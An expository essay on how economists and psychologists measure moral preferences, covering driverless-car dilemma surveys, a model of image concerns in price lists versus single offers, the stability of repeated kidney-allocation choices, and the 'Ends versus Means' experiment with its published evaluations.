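In a survey of 182 people, 76% thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In another survey, only 23% approved of sacrificing the passenger to save a single pedestrian. People who imagined riding with a family member still rated the sacrifice above the midpoint of the morality scale. But their median likelihood of buying a car that would make this sacrifice was 19 on a scale that went up to 100, compared with 50 for a car that always protected its passengers.

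Another 267 people divided 100 points among several ways of programming a car, once for each of three questions. The car that would kill its passenger to save ten people got a median of 50 points for morality, 50 for how comfortable respondents were with other people's cars working that way, and 33 for buying one themselves.

Nobody in these surveys bought anything, so the answers about buying were as hypothetical as the answers about morality. The difference between them therefore doesn't prove that moral approval is empty talk, as an economist might conclude. Respondents who wanted to look virtuous could have claimed that they would buy the self-sacrificing car, and most did not. Harsanyi's two sets of preferences fit the pattern well, since people gave an impartial answer about morality and a partial one about their own car.

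Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma. Respondents seemed to agree that everyone would be better off if all cars minimised deaths, but each person is safer in a car that puts its passengers first. Respondents did not welcome a law covering all cars, although it would remove the temptation to choose such a car and might be expected to appeal to people who sincerely held the principle. Even when they imagined only themselves as the victim, with ten lives to save, their average support for regulation was below the midpoint of the scale. Their median likelihood of buying a car was 59 without the regulation and 21 with it. The researchers worried that, by delaying a safer technology, such a law could cause more deaths than it prevented.

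Respondents' opposition to a law is stronger evidence that they are insincere than their reluctance to buy is, though it is far from decisive. Many people admire those who donate a kidney to a stranger but would be horrified if a government made such donations compulsory.

### Who decides what counts as considered?

Someone has to decide when a judgment is considered enough to count, and researchers who discard answers that look prejudiced may end up measuring their own opinions. Harsanyi made a similar exclusion in his ethical theory. He insisted that people's own preferences are the final standard of what is good for them, but he gave no weight to sadism, envy, resentment or malice when adding up the good of society, even if these survive full information and careful thought. That may be sound ethics, but a survey researcher who did the same would make respondents seem kinder than their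 answers showed.

Fixing the conditions before seeing any answers would be safer. Researchers could give everyone the same facts, have them read the best argument against their view, and ask again a week later. In *The idea of justice*, Sen asks for similar scrutiny of moral feelings. A sense of injustice is a signal that can move us, he says, but we still have to examine whether it is sound. Even then, someone must choose the facts and the arguments, and hearing a debate may change people's values.

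Self-flattery is harder to deal with, since people lose nothing by exaggerating in a questionnaire. The driverless-car surveys suggest that people will sometimes admit to selfishness, perhaps because wanting to protect one's family isn't shameful. They may be less willing to admit that they would take 100 euros and let a stranger die. Anonymous respondents have no one else to impress, but they can still enjoy having picked the generous answer.

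## The view that image concerns distort paid choices too

Suppose that treating the five patients is worth 70 euros to a student in Bonn, and that feeling like a decent person afterwards is worth another 40. The student gives up the 100 euros, and an economist concludes that the student values the treatment at 100 euros or more. That conclusion is wrong, even though the money was real, because the student would have given up at most 70 euros for the treatment alone.

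Researchers who hold this view accept that stated values are weak evidence when no money is at stake. But they think a paid choice reflects both how much someone values a deed and how much they value looking like the kind of person who does it. The value of looking good can be large, and it varies with the method. Two methods that in theory both reward honest answers can therefore produce different prices for the same deed from the same people.

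### How people impress themselves

Paying to impress oneself is harder to explain than paying to impress a neighbour, because donors presumably know why they are donating. Bénabou and Henkel (2025), in *Identity as Self-Image*, a review of the economic research, answer that people don't know their own motives very well. They draw on the psychologist Daryl Bem, who argued in 1972 that people work out their own attitudes partly by watching what they do.

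When choosing, the student has some sense of how much the patients matter to them. A month later that feeling has faded, but the student still remembers donating and judges their own character from the donation, much as a stranger would. A student who half expects this can donate now to think well of themselves later. Economists call this self-signalling. It depends on forgetting, because a student who could recall the original feeling perfectly would learn nothing from the donation.

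A good self-image is pleasant and can also be useful. Bénabou and Henkel mention that confidence helps people persevere, and that people can more easily convince others they have a virtue if they believe it themselves.

The theory gives a reason why the students in Zurich might have felt entitled to act worse after a good deed. The deed had given them fresh evidence that they were decent, so they could act worse and still think well of themselves. The theory also suggests why some people refuse to discuss a price at all. Even working out what they would charge for disloyalty may make them think worse of themselves, so they avoid the question. The witness who replies that testimony is not for sale may be acting on principle, or may not want to find out what price they would accept.

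The theory that image concerns distort paid choices is flexible enough to explain almost any donation after the fact. A formal model is useful because it commits the theory to predictions that could turn out to be false.

### Three effects in words

*Eliciting Moral Preferences* (Bénabou, Falk and colleagues, 2022), an early version of the Bonn paper, describes two friends, here called Alice and Bob, who might volunteer to tutor children. For the children's sake, Alice would travel up to 39 minutes and Bob up to 27. Half of all people are like Alice and half like Bob, and others can tell them apart only by what they agree to. Each would travel 12 extra minutes to look like an Alice instead of a Bob, and 6 to look average.

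A recruiter asks Alice and Bob about a school 30 minutes away. Alice agrees. The trip is 3 minutes longer than Bob would like, but he agrees too, because people will then take him for average, and that is worth 6 minutes to him. If the school had been 40 minutes away, Alice would have agreed to stand out. Bob would have declined, because the trip would have been 13 minutes longer than he would like, and no reputation is worth that much to him.

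Now suppose recruiters for both schools arrive together, and the one from the more distant school asks first. Alice agrees and Bob declines, which shows everyone that Alice is more generous. Agreeing to the nearer school would no longer make Bob look as generous as Alice, so he declines that too. This is the discouragement effect, in which additional requests make it harder for people to seem more generous than they are, and those who can't manage it give up.

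The other two effects come from chance. In one example, a form lists four schools that are 10, 30, 40 and 50 minutes away. Volunteers tick the ones they would accept, and the organisation then draws one school at random. They go if they ticked it and stay at home if they didn't. If Bob answers honestly, he ticks only the nearest school. The cheap-talk effect arises because, if he also ticks the schools 30 and 40 minutes away, there is an even chance that neither is drawn and he doesn't have to make a longer trip because of his extra ticks.

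If the draw falls on one of these schools, it may be the nearer one, so on average Bob travels 8 minutes too far instead of 13, which is the cheap-act effect. Combined with the chance that the draw falls elsewhere, this cuts his expected loss to 4 minutes. If Alice has ticked the same three schools, Bob accepts that loss to look average and pledges to make a trip he would have refused if asked about it directly.

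A price list produces all three effects. The first reduces the number of good deeds people sign up for and the other two increase it, so the net effect depends on how much people care about their image.

### One offer at one price

Bénabou and colleagues set out the model formally in the 2024 version of the paper, which *Games and Economic Behavior* published in 2026, according to Erasmus University Rotterdam. Under direct elicitation, a person's utility is

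(*ve* − *c*)*a* + μ·*v̂*(*a*).

- *a* is 1 if the person does the good deed and 0 if they do not.
- *c* is what the deed costs them, such as the 100 euros they forgo.
- *e* is the amount of good the deed does for others.
- *v* is how much the person cares about each unit of that good, so *ve* is what the deed is worth to them apart from image.
- *v̂*(*a*) is the average *v* of the people who make choice *a* at that cost. This is the reputation the choice earns.
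- μ is the strength of image concerns. It rises with the visibility of the choice and with how much people care about looking good.

There are two types of people. A share ρ has a high value, *v*ᴴ, the rest have a low value, *v*ᴸ, and the average is *v̄*. For example, set *e* to 1 and suppose Alice values the deed at 100 euros and Bob at 40. If half the people are like Alice and half like Bob, ρ is one half and *v̄* is 70. Both types are consequentialists who weigh costs and benefits and recognise no duty, but they also like to look good.

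Let μ be 0.1, so that each extra euro of apparent generosity is worth ten cents. At a price of 42 euros, Bob loses 2 euros by giving. If everyone gives, a giver's reputation is 70, while anyone who refuses looks like a Bob, at 40. The difference of 30 is worth 3 euros to him, so he gives. In general, three prices determine what happens:

- Every Bob gives below *v*ᴸ*e* + μ(*v̄* − *v*ᴸ), which is 43 euros.
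- No Bob gives above *v*ᴸ*e* + μ(*v*ᴴ − *v*ᴸ), which is 46 euros, because even passing for an Alice is worth only 6 euros to him.
- Alice gives below *v*ᴴ*e* + μ(*v*ᴴ − *v̄*), which is 103 euros.

Between 43 and 46 euros, some Bobs give and others do not. As Bobs stop giving, giving becomes more impressive, so the remaining ones continue to give. If μ is zero, the image terms vanish and the limits equal the true values of 40 and 100 euros.

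### One list with many prices

On a price list, each person in effect names a limit *c*. The computer draws a price *c̃*, and the deed goes ahead at that price only if *c̃* is no higher than *c*. The person's expected utility is

E[(*ve* − *c̃*) if *c̃* ≤ *c*, otherwise 0] + μ·E[*v* | *c*].

The first term is the expected gain from the deed, and the second is the reputation from claiming *c*. If μ is zero, only the first term matters, and people do best by claiming exactly what the deed is worth to them, as with any random price. The list then agrees with direct elicitation.

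Once μ is positive, the methods reward different things. In a single offer, a yes earns the same reputation whether the person barely agreed or would have paid double. On a list, observers see the limit itself, so Bob can pass for Alice only by claiming as much as she does. His expected loss from a claim above his true value is

L(*c*) = (chance that the price falls between *v*ᴸ*e* and *c*) × (average price in that range − *v*ᴸ*e*).

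The first factor is the cheap-talk effect and the second is the cheap-act effect. If every price from 0 to 200 euros is equally likely, the formula becomes L(*c*) = (*c* − 40)²/400, the same rule that gave the small penalties for lying on the Bonn list. If Bob claims 100 euros, there is a 30% chance that he overpays, by 30 euros on average, so he expects to lose 9 euros. Claiming 200 euros costs him an expected 64 euros, while saying yes to a single offer at 200 euros would cost him 160.

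Comparing these losses with the value of a better image gives three thresholds for μ. Looking like Alice instead of himself is worth 60μ euros to Bob. This is less than the 9-euro loss as long as μ is below 9/60, or 0.15, so Alice can claim her true 100 euros and Bob won't copy her. Above that, she has to exaggerate to deter him. Once μ reaches 64/60, or 1.07, even a claim of 200 euros no longer deters him, and he makes the same claim some of the time. Once μ passes 64/30, or 2.13, he is better off claiming 200 euros even if everyone else does too and he looks only average.

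| Strength of image concerns (μ) | Alice claims | Bob claims |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.15 | 100 euros | 40 euros |
| 0.15 to 1.07 | 100 rising to 200 euros | 40 euros |
| 1.07 to 2.13 | 200 euros | sometimes 200 euros, otherwise 40 |
| Above 2.13 | 200 euros | 200 euros |

The second row shows that a list can exaggerate the differences between people. At a μ of 0.5, Alice claims about 150 euros while Bob still gives his true value, so the list shows a gap of 110 euros between them when the real gap is 60.

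### Where the methods cross

The paper's main result is that weak image concerns produce more good deeds under direct elicitation than on the price list, while strong image concerns produce more on the price list. The table applies the model to Alice and Bob.

| μ | Price | Share who give, direct elicitation | Share who give, price list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42 euros | 50% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 42 euros | 100% | 50% |
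| 0.1 | 102 euros | 50% | 0% |
| 3 | 150 euros | 82% | 100% |
| 3 | 195 euros | 0% | 100% |

At a μ of 0.1, discouragement dominates. With a single offer of 42 euros, Bob can improve his reputation for 2 euros. On the list, a claim of 42 would still mark him as a Bob. He would have to claim 100 to improve his reputation, and that would cost him more than the improvement is worth.

At a μ of 3, the cheap-act effect dominates. Everyone claims 200 euros on the list because they expect to pay much less. In a single offer at 150 euros, Bob would have to pay the full amount, which is 110 more than the deed is worth to him. Giving is worthwhile for him only if it raises his reputation by 110/3, or about 37, to 77. The average giver has a *v* of 77 when all the Alices and about 64% of the Bobs give, or 82% of the population.

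With a uniform list, the average price a person pays is half their claim, so the discount grows from 50 euros on a claim of 100 to 100 euros on a claim of 200. Bénabou and colleagues show that the discount also grows with the claim under many other distributions of prices. The cheap-talk effect fades as the claim rises, because a person who claims 200 euros will certainly have to follow through.

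Between these extremes, either method can produce more giving, depending on the price. When μ is 0.5, half of people give on the list at both 50 and 130 euros. In a single offer, everyone gives at 50 euros and nobody does at 130.

Agreement between the two methods does not show that their numbers are accurate. Above a μ of about 5.3, Alice and Bob would both give at any price up to 200 euros under either method, so the methods would agree perfectly and both would overstate Bob's value fivefold. Disagreement between the methods can still help test the theory, because if people simply wanted to look good, they would give more under both methods and there would be no reversal. Bénabou and colleagues designed their experiment in Bonn to look for a reversal.

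### Refusing every price

Bénabou and colleagues opened the 2022 version of their paper with Kant's 1785 line that "everything has either a price or a dignity". A participant who turns down all 21 offers on the Bonn list seems to treat a life as having a dignity. Bénabou and colleagues call such a person observationally deontological, meaning that their answers match those of someone who would not take any amount of money for a life.

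But Bob gives the same answers once μ exceeds 2.13. He values the deed at 40 euros and recognises no duty to do it, but he has calculated that turning down 200 euros is a cheap way to look good. The model allows for people with real principles, whose *v* is infinite, but everyone in a group could refuse every offer even if none of them had such principles.

A longer price list would not rule out image concerns. Suppose the computer drew prices from an exponential distribution with an average of 100 euros, so that any price was possible but higher prices were rarer. Vowing to refuse every price would then cost Bob about 67 euros on average, barely more than on the Bonn list. In the model, the expected loss is finite whenever the average price is finite, so strong enough image concerns can always outweigh it.

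Researchers can raise the cost of pretending by making high prices more common. On a uniform list that went up to 1,000 euros, Bob would be certain to refuse every price only if his μ were above 15.4. Such a list would expose more bluffers, but the researchers would need to be able to pay someone 1,000 euros.

### When a choice may never count

Bénabou and colleagues carried out the decisions of only about one participant in ten. Let *p* be the probability that a choice counts. If other people, or the chooser's own memory, register the choice whether or not anyone carries it out, utility in a single offer becomes

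*p*(*ve* − *c*)*a* + μ·*v̂*(*a*).

Dividing everything by *p* changes nobody's decision and gives

(*ve* − *c*)*a* + (μ/*p*)·*v̂*(*a*).

This is the original formula with μ/*p* in place of μ, and the same holds for the list. A one-in-ten chance that a choice counts therefore has the same effect as making people care ten times as much about their image. Suppose μ is 0.3. If Alice and Bob were certain their choices would count, Alice would claim about 125 euros on the list and Bob 40. With a one-in-ten chance, they behave as if μ were 3, and both turn down 200 euros.

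Bénabou and colleagues point out that carrying out only some of the choices affects both methods equally, so comparing them remains fair. But neither method gives the prices people would accept if every choice counted. To save money, many experiments pay only a few participants, which on this theory distorts the results when the choices are moral.

As *p* approaches zero, the question becomes almost purely hypothetical and the ratio μ/*p* grows without limit. Even someone who hardly cares about their image should then give the generous answer, and the answers should no longer distinguish Alice from Bob. This last step is inferred from the formula; the paper does not prove it. Bénabou and Henkel argue similarly, without the algebra, that people can signal generosity without giving anything up when nothing depends on their answer, and that hypothetical bias should be largest for goods that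 reflect on a person's character.

The inference goes too far if taken literally. Hypothetical bias is moderate in the typical survey, and many respondents to hypothetical questions admit to ungenerous preferences. The studies of Japanese orange buyers and of German and French investors also fit the theory poorly. Choices about carbon footprints and sustainable funds might reflect on a buyer's character, yet neither study found a significant bias.

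One explanation is that people get less credit for an imagined good deed. If a choice with a one-in-a-hundred chance of counting earned only a hundredth of the usual admiration, μ would fall in proportion to *p*, their ratio would stay the same and there would be no bias. To predict the size of hypothetical bias from this theory, researchers would need to know how quickly the credit shrinks as *p* falls.

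The theory also contradicts the argument that people answer surveys truthfully if their answers have any chance of influencing policy. If respondents care about their image, their answers will be nearly as distorted with a small chance as with none. In the Quebec vote on planting trees, the survey matched the paid votes only among respondents who believed they had influence. This fits the image theory, though those respondents may just have been more careful.

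### What the model assumes

The assumption that there are only two types of people matters most. In a 2023 version of the paper, Bénabou and colleagues discuss what happens when people's values vary continuously. Image concerns still increase giving both in single offers and on the list, and strong ones still lead to more giving on the list than in single offers. The prediction for weak image concerns becomes ambiguous, with the least generous people giving more in single offers and the most generous giving more on the list.

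Their equations imply that if people's values are spread evenly from 0 to 200 euros and μ is 0.1, everyone's limit rises by 10 euros in single offers. On the list, the least generous person adds nothing, but the exaggeration climbs quickly towards 20 euros as values increase. Almost everyone who values the deed at more than about 4 euros exaggerates more on the list, so it produces more good deeds even though image concerns are weak. With two types, Bob has to go from 40 to 100 euros to improve his reputation, but here a small exaggeration is enough because there is always someone slightly more generous to imitate.

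The model also assumes that people are risk-neutral, so that a one-in-ten chance of losing 100 euros is as bad as losing 10 euros for certain. Someone who dislikes risk might make a more modest claim for fear of having to give up 190 euros. Because the sums are small, risk aversion probably matters less than the number of types.

The model needs a third assumption because its formulas sometimes allow more than one outcome. With a single offer at 105 euros and μ at 0.1, Alice keeps her money if nobody gives, because there is then no shame in refusing. But if all the Alices give, anyone who refuses looks like a Bob, and Alice pays to avoid that. Both outcomes are stable, and Bénabou and colleagues select the one where nobody gives because it leaves both types better off. Real donors, however, can easily get stuck in an expensive custom that most of them would be glad to drop.

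On the list, everyone might claim 100 euros if observers thought badly of anyone who claimed a different amount. The authors rule this out by assuming that observers take anyone who claims slightly more to be someone like Alice, since a higher claim costs her less than it costs Bob. That assumption seems reasonable when someone claims 110 euros, but it is less convincing in a group that dislikes show-offs.

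Finally, everyone in the model cares equally about their image. If some people are vainer than others, a conspicuous donation may suggest vanity more than generosity, and making choices more visible could reduce giving.

### Using a price that includes image

Whether image concerns distort a measurement depends on what the measurement is for. A charity estimating how much a public appeal will raise should include them, because they will affect what donors give. A government deciding how much a treatment programme is worth should be more careful. In the model, total reputation is fixed. When only Alice gives, her reputation is 100 and Bob's is 40, and when both give, each has 70. The money people spend on image therefore buys nothing for the group as a whole, and adding up what they are willing to pay overstates the value of the treatment.

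Bénabou and colleagues suggest estimating the two parts separately. Researchers could ask people to bid both for the good deed and for having others see their choice, then use both sets of bids to estimate how much people care about each. This should work better for social image than for self-image, because experimenters can hide a choice from everyone except the person who makes it.

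## The view that the question and the situation make the answer

Some psychologists think people often have no ranking of the options until someone asks for one, and then put one together from whatever the question brings to mind. A student who has never wondered what a stranger's treatment is worth may arrive at 70 euros partly because the list runs from 0 to 200. These psychologists therefore doubt that the Bonn student already values the tuberculosis donation at some amount that a good enough method would uncover. Economists who trust paid choices, philosophers who trust considered judgment and theorists of image concerns all assume that the student does.

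### Preferences made on the spot

The idea of constructed preference grew out of gambling experiments that the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic published in 1971. They offered people pairs of bets with similar average winnings. One bet in each pair gave a good chance of a small prize, such as an 80% chance of 10 euros, and the other gave a small chance of a large prize, such as a 10% chance of 80 euros. Many people chose the safer bet, but many of them named a higher price for the risky one when asked for the lowest price at which they would sell each bet.

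Someone with a single ranking of the bets should not choose one and set a higher price on the other. The usual explanation is that people naming a price start from the size of the prize, because both are sums of money, and then adjust too little for the odds. People choosing between the bets give more weight to the chance of winning.

Lichtenstein and Slovic later found the same reversals among gamblers in a Las Vegas casino. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected that the effect would disappear under proper incentives, so they ran experiments with real payments and the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak method. In 1979 they reported that the reversals persisted. This is a problem for the economists' view, since real money and a rule that rewards honesty were supposed to reveal what people really want.

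In 1993, Lichtenstein, Slovic and Robin Gregory applied the idea to environmental surveys. They argued that hardly anyone has a ready-made price for a clean river, and that survey designers should work more like architects helping people build a value than archaeologists digging one up. Someone who accepts this will also doubt that careful reflection uncovers a person's true moral preferences, since reflection may be another way of building them.

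The claim is more plausible for hard or unfamiliar moral questions than for questions like whether it is wrong to torture children, on which most people already have an opinion. If it is true of hard questions, people should often answer the same one differently on different days, and someone who puts a principle first in one situation may well abandon it in the next. Researchers can check both predictions.

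### The same patients, day after day

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, checked whether people repeat their answers. They asked Americans to decide which of two invented patients should receive the only available kidney. Participants judged 60 pairs in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. The researchers repeated six of the pairs across sessions, reordering the patients and their details to make the repetition harder to spot. In the larger of two studies, the six pairs appeared twice in every session. The researchers recruited 82 people for that study and analysed responses from the 52 who gave at least 300 answers.

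Three of the repeated pairs were easy, and more than 99% of answers favoured the same patient. The other three divided people. In one of them, the first patient would gain 10 years of life, could work 20 hours a week after the transplant, had been waiting for five years, looked after one elderly relative and was underweight. The second would gain 20 years, could work 40 hours a week, had been waiting for three years, had no dependents and was obese. People chose the first patient 53% of the time.

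Boerstler and colleagues measured stability as how often a person gave their more frequent answer. Someone who answered by tossing a coin would score about 59% over twenty presentations, because chance alone puts one answer slightly ahead. Stability averaged at least 99% for the easy pairs and between 86% and 88% for the divisive ones. Only five of the 52 people never changed their answer to any of the six pairs.

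From these scores and their spread, we can estimate that between 17% and 20% of people would answer one of the divisive questions differently if asked it on two occasions. This is close to earlier results for sacrificial dilemmas such as the trolley problem. Boerstler and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong in which 8 to 20% of participants changed their minds about whether someone should sacrifice a few people to save more.

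Haste does not seem to be the cause, since people took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice. For the pair described above, those answers took 13.7 seconds on average, against 9.1 for the usual choice. Complexity does not explain much either, since people answered one of the easy pairs with 99% stability even though its options differed in all five features.

The best predictor was how close the decision was for the person making it. For each participant, the researchers estimated how much weight each feature carried, using the formula

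log(chance of choosing A / chance of choosing B) = β₁(a₁ − b₁) + β₂(a₂ − b₂) + …

Here a₁ and b₁ are the two patients' values on the first feature, such as years of life gained, and β₁ is the weight the participant gives it. The sum on the right is the gap in priority between the patients. With a gap of zero, the participant is equally likely to choose either. With a gap of 2, the participant chooses the favoured patient 88% of the time, and with a gap of 5, more than 99%. Across the divisive pairs, people with smaller gaps gave less stable answers, with a correlation of 0.43. (A correlation of 1 means that two measures rise together perfectly, and 0 means that neither helps to predict the other.)

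This pattern doesn't require constructed preferences. A person with a settled ranking and slightly noisy judgment would waver over close calls and be steady elsewhere. Boerstler and colleagues also point out that some participants may have been indifferent between the two patients. Whatever its cause, the wavering makes measurement harder, because close calls reveal the most about how a person trades one consideration against another.

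The much greater instability in a further analysis comes largely from having few answers per session. The researchers trained a statistical model on each person's answers from each session and used it to predict the person's choice between every possible pair of patients. In the larger study, models from two sessions of the same person agreed on 80% of pairs on average, while models of two different people agreed on 73%. These figures are not directly comparable, because the models of different people drew on all their sessions, whereas each session model had at most 60 answers to learn from. When the researchers simulated people who always applied a fixed rule, models from separate sessions still agreed on only 89% of pairs. Fitting models to so few answers therefore accounts for about 11 of the 20 percentage points of disagreement between sessions.

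### Six tasks that set results against principles

People might answer a single question consistently and still have no general moral outlook. To test for one, Bénabou, Falk and Henkel (2024), in *Ends versus Means*, gave the same people six tasks in which consequentialists and deontologists should choose differently. Most were ends-versus-means choices, in which the better result requires an objectionable act and the choice doesn't affect the chooser's own pay. The participants, mostly German students, completed two online sessions a week apart, one with the six tasks and the other with standard games about generosity. The analysis covers 548 of the 593 people who finished.

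They started from a choice that hardly anyone finds difficult. Participants could direct 15 euros to a charity for children with cancer or 2 euros to another participant, and 93% chose the charity. The researchers dropped the few who preferred to give the 2 euros, because the two moral theories make no opposing predictions for them. Four of the six tasks are variations on this choice:

- In the lying game, another participant picks between two options without knowing what either does. One sends 15 euros to the charity and the other pays that participant 2 euros. To get the donation, the sender has to claim falsely that the first option pays the other participant more. Senders know that over 90% of people follow the message.
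- In the bribe game, the chooser can donate 15 euros or give 2 euros to a partner who controls a separate donation of 20 euros. The partner will release the 20 euros only in return for the 2 euros, so paying gets the charity 5 euros more. The instructions never mention the word "bribe".
- In the statement task, the charity gets 15 euros if the participant anonymously submits the sentence "I support the destruction of the environment." Submitting a sentence in favour of protecting the environment earns another participant 2 euros instead.
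- In the group donation game, six people can each preserve or cancel a 15-euro donation. The last to decide learns that someone has already cancelled it. That person can still choose the option that would have preserved it, which now does nothing, or can give 2 euros to someone outside the group.

The fifth task was about obeying a pointless rule. Participants moved a stick figure past a row of red traffic lights and lost money for every second it took. The instructions included a rule to wait for green, but nobody enforced it, and waiting cost participants about 2 euros. Only this task put their own pay at stake.

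The sixth was a trolley problem with tuberculosis patients. The researchers had set aside 380 euros to treat five people in one Indian state, which would save one life on average. Participants could redirect the money to another state, where the researchers would triple it and treat 15 people, saving three lives. On the screen, a skull moved along a track towards three figures, and participants could pull a slider to send it towards one instead.

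| Task | Share choosing principle over the better result | Correlation with the trolley choice |
|---|---|---|
| Bribe game | 20% | 0.05 |
| Trolley problem | 22% | |
| Group donation game | 32% | 0.05 |
| Rule-following | 37% | 0.03 |
| Lying game | 39% | 0.16 |
| Statement | 44% | 0.06 |

In every task, a sizeable minority refused to do what a consequentialist would do. Economists usually model people as caring only about outcomes, and such a model would mispredict between a fifth and nearly half of these decisions.

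### A trolley problem with real patients

Some participants knew that the researchers would carry out each trolley decision with a probability of 10%, while the others knew that no donation would follow. In the first group, 24% left the money where it was, compared with 21% in the second. All of them also answered the classic version with a train and a track, a week earlier or later, and about a quarter of each group declined to sacrifice the one person. Neither real patients nor a realistic story made a significant difference, although the sample was only large enough to reliably detect a gap of about 10 percentage points.

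The researchers eventually carried out 23 people's decisions, which paid for the treatment of 265 patients and saved an estimated 53 lives. Those totals imply that 15 of the 23 had redirected the money.

Participants might have ignored a 10% chance that their choice would count. Bénabou and colleagues checked this with the Bonn price list, on which people choose between the tuberculosis donation and cash. When 100 euros was on offer, 71% of people who only imagined the choice said they would save the life, but only 48% did so when their choice had an 8 to 10% chance of counting. The small chance clearly mattered to people who stood to gain money. In the trolley task, people give up nothing whichever option they choose, so real stakes can't reveal a similar temptation. Other researchers who have staged trolley problems with apparently real consequences disagree on whether people act as they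 say they would.

### One answer does not predict the next

Most people who refused to sacrifice a patient did not also refuse to lie and to pay the bribe. They should have refused all three if some people were deontologists and others consequentialists. The 15 correlations between pairs of tasks range from −0.09 to 0.19, and most are close to zero.

Even the trolley choice's one significant correlation, with lying, is a modest 0.16. It implies that about 54% of those who left the donation alone told the truth in the lying game, compared with about 35% of those who redirected it. That difference is real, but anyone who used the trolley choice to guess who would lie would be wrong very often.

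Choices in three other tasks were also weakly correlated, with correlations between 0.14 and 0.19. People who refused the bribe were somewhat more likely to refuse the repugnant statement and to stand by the cancelled donation. In all three tasks, the principled option is also the nicer-sounding one. Among participants who did well on the comprehension quizzes, the correlations fell to between 0 and 0.09, so some of the link may come from people who misunderstood the tasks and picked whatever sounded right.

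The number of principled choices each person made shows the same lack of pattern. Suppose that everyone decided each task independently, with the probabilities in the table above. The predicted and actual distributions would then be almost identical:

| Principled choices out of six | If the tasks were unrelated | Actual share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9% | about 10% |
| One | 28% | about 27% |
| Two or three | 55% | about 50% |
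| Four or more | 9% | about 10% |

Bénabou and colleagues describe the tenth of participants who never put principle first as behaving like standard economic agents. The first row suggests they may not be a distinct type, since chance alone would produce nearly as many.

Noise alone probably doesn't explain why the correlations between tasks are so low. Careless answers would weaken the correlations even if people had a strong moral outlook, but answers to the tuberculosis trolley and the classic trolley had a correlation of 0.50, although participants gave them a week apart. If the other tasks were about as noisy as the trolley, correcting for noise would roughly double the correlations between tasks, so 0.05 would become 0.10, which is still very low.

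The same figure of 0.50 is evidence against the idea that small changes of setting easily sway people. It implies that about 18% of participants gave different answers to the two trolley problems, one about a runaway train and the other about treating a disease in India. This is within the range that researchers have found when they repeat the same dilemma, so these numbers give no sign that the new setting changed more answers than asking again later would have.

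### Generosity carries over

The standard games in the other session were self-versus-other choices, in which the chooser's gain is someone else's loss. Participants split 20 euros with the cancer charity in two dictator games. The money started out as theirs in the first game and as the charity's in the second. They also played a trust game, in which one player sends money that the researchers triple and the other decides how much to return, and a public goods game, in which contributions to a common pot benefit everyone. In the final game, they rewarded another player for choosing a lottery that favoured the charity, or because the lottery happened to pay out to it.

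Here people were much more consistent. The amount a person gave in the first dictator game predicted their behaviour in all the other games, with correlations from 0.20 to 0.65. The highest figure slightly overstates the consistency, because it compares two versions of the same dictator game. But giving to the charity also correlated at 0.40 with contributions to the common pot, and at 0.31 and 0.38 with two measures of how much people returned in the trust game.

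Bénabou and colleagues also looked for a single underlying factor in each set of choices. If six tasks are unrelated, the strongest factor explains about 17% of the variation. It explained about 23% in the six tasks about principles, and between 39% and 50% in the generosity games, depending on which six of the nine measures the researchers included. The generosity games remained consistent when the researchers reduced them to two categories, so the contrast isn't just a result of recording generosity in euros and principle as a yes or no.

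This is good evidence that people differ in how readily they give up money for others, and it supports the economists' practice of measuring that readiness with a simple game. It does not show that the common factor is pure generosity, because a student who is short of rent has a reason to keep the money in every game and might look selfish throughout.

Participants' generosity was also almost unrelated to whether they stuck to a rule. Those who refused to redirect the tuberculosis donation gave the charity an average of 6.50 euros out of 20 in the dictator game, and those who redirected it gave 13 cents more. Yet earlier research that Bénabou and colleagues cite found that people regard those who stick to rules in such dilemmas as more moral and trustworthy.

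### When both principles agree

Forty-four per cent turned down 15 euros for sick children over an anonymous sentence that nobody would ever use. That is a high share, and many of them may not have understood what the sentence would do. Bénabou and colleagues gave quizzes on most of the tasks, and at the end of the session about 80% of participants could still recall the consequences of the statement and of the group donation game. Among people who got everything right the first time, the share of principled choices still ranged from 17% to 38%.

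The researchers also ran "aligned" versions of the tasks, in which the better result no longer requires an objectionable act. In the aligned lying game, the truthful message triggers the donation. In the aligned statement task, the charity gets its money if the participant supports protecting the environment. According to the trial registry, Bénabou and colleagues filed the plan for this check in November 2023, more than two years after registering the original experiment. Of the 122 new participants they analysed, between 88% and 96% chose the option that both principles favour.

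If the 44% who refused to make the repugnant statement had done so out of confusion, a similar share should have picked the wrong sentence in the aligned version, which was just as complicated. Only 4% did, which is strong evidence that most participants understood the tasks and noticed the conflict.

The check is much weaker evidence that those who refused were acting on a moral duty. In the aligned statement task, people can help the charity, express their opinion and avoid an embarrassing sentence all at once. Their nearly unanimous choice therefore doesn't show which of these mattered to participants in the original task, who had to choose between them. Some of those participants may have believed that it is wrong to endorse something false, while others may just have found the sentence unpleasant. The new participants also faced only the aligned versions, so the check can't show whether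 any individual is consistent.

### Many rules, or none

The Unjournal, an organisation that publishes expert evaluations of working papers, asked David Hugh-Jones and Valerio Capraro to assess the experiment. Both praised it, rating it 70 and 85 out of 100, but neither thought it showed that deontological preferences are unstable in general.

According to The Unjournal, Capraro's main objection is that there are many deontological rules, and a person whose choices vary across several of them may still hold each one firmly. For example, a journalist might never lie but cross on red every morning, while a driving instructor might always wait at the lights but tell white lies. Each could answer the same way every week for years. If half the participants were like the journalist and half like the instructor, telling the truth and waiting at red lights would be negatively correlated. Similarly,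 a vegetarian who drinks alcohol isn't inconsistent, although both habits concern what to consume.

Capraro (2025), in *Evaluation 2 of "Ends versus Means"*, also warns that the trolley task may misrepresent Kant's categorical imperative, the principle that one should act only on rules one could want everyone to follow. The warning has some merit, because Bénabou and colleagues treat redirecting the donation as actively harming a patient, but the patient is dying of tuberculosis, which the participant did not cause. On Philippa Foot's distinction, the choice is arguably between helping one person and helping three, and many people who believe in strict duties would help the three. Setting the money aside for the first group may have created some obligation to them, but withdrawing help is not obviously the same as killing.

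Hugh-Jones doubted that some of the games bring the intended moral rules to mind. If a game doesn't, participants' choices in it cannot show whether they hold those rules. David Reinstein, who managed the evaluation for The Unjournal, shared this doubt. He thought that giving a fellow participant two euros so that a charity gets more does not feel much like bribing a public official, and that the lie is closer to a bluff in poker than to an important lie in real life. The bribe game had the lowest share of refusals, as we would expect if few participants saw a bribe in it.

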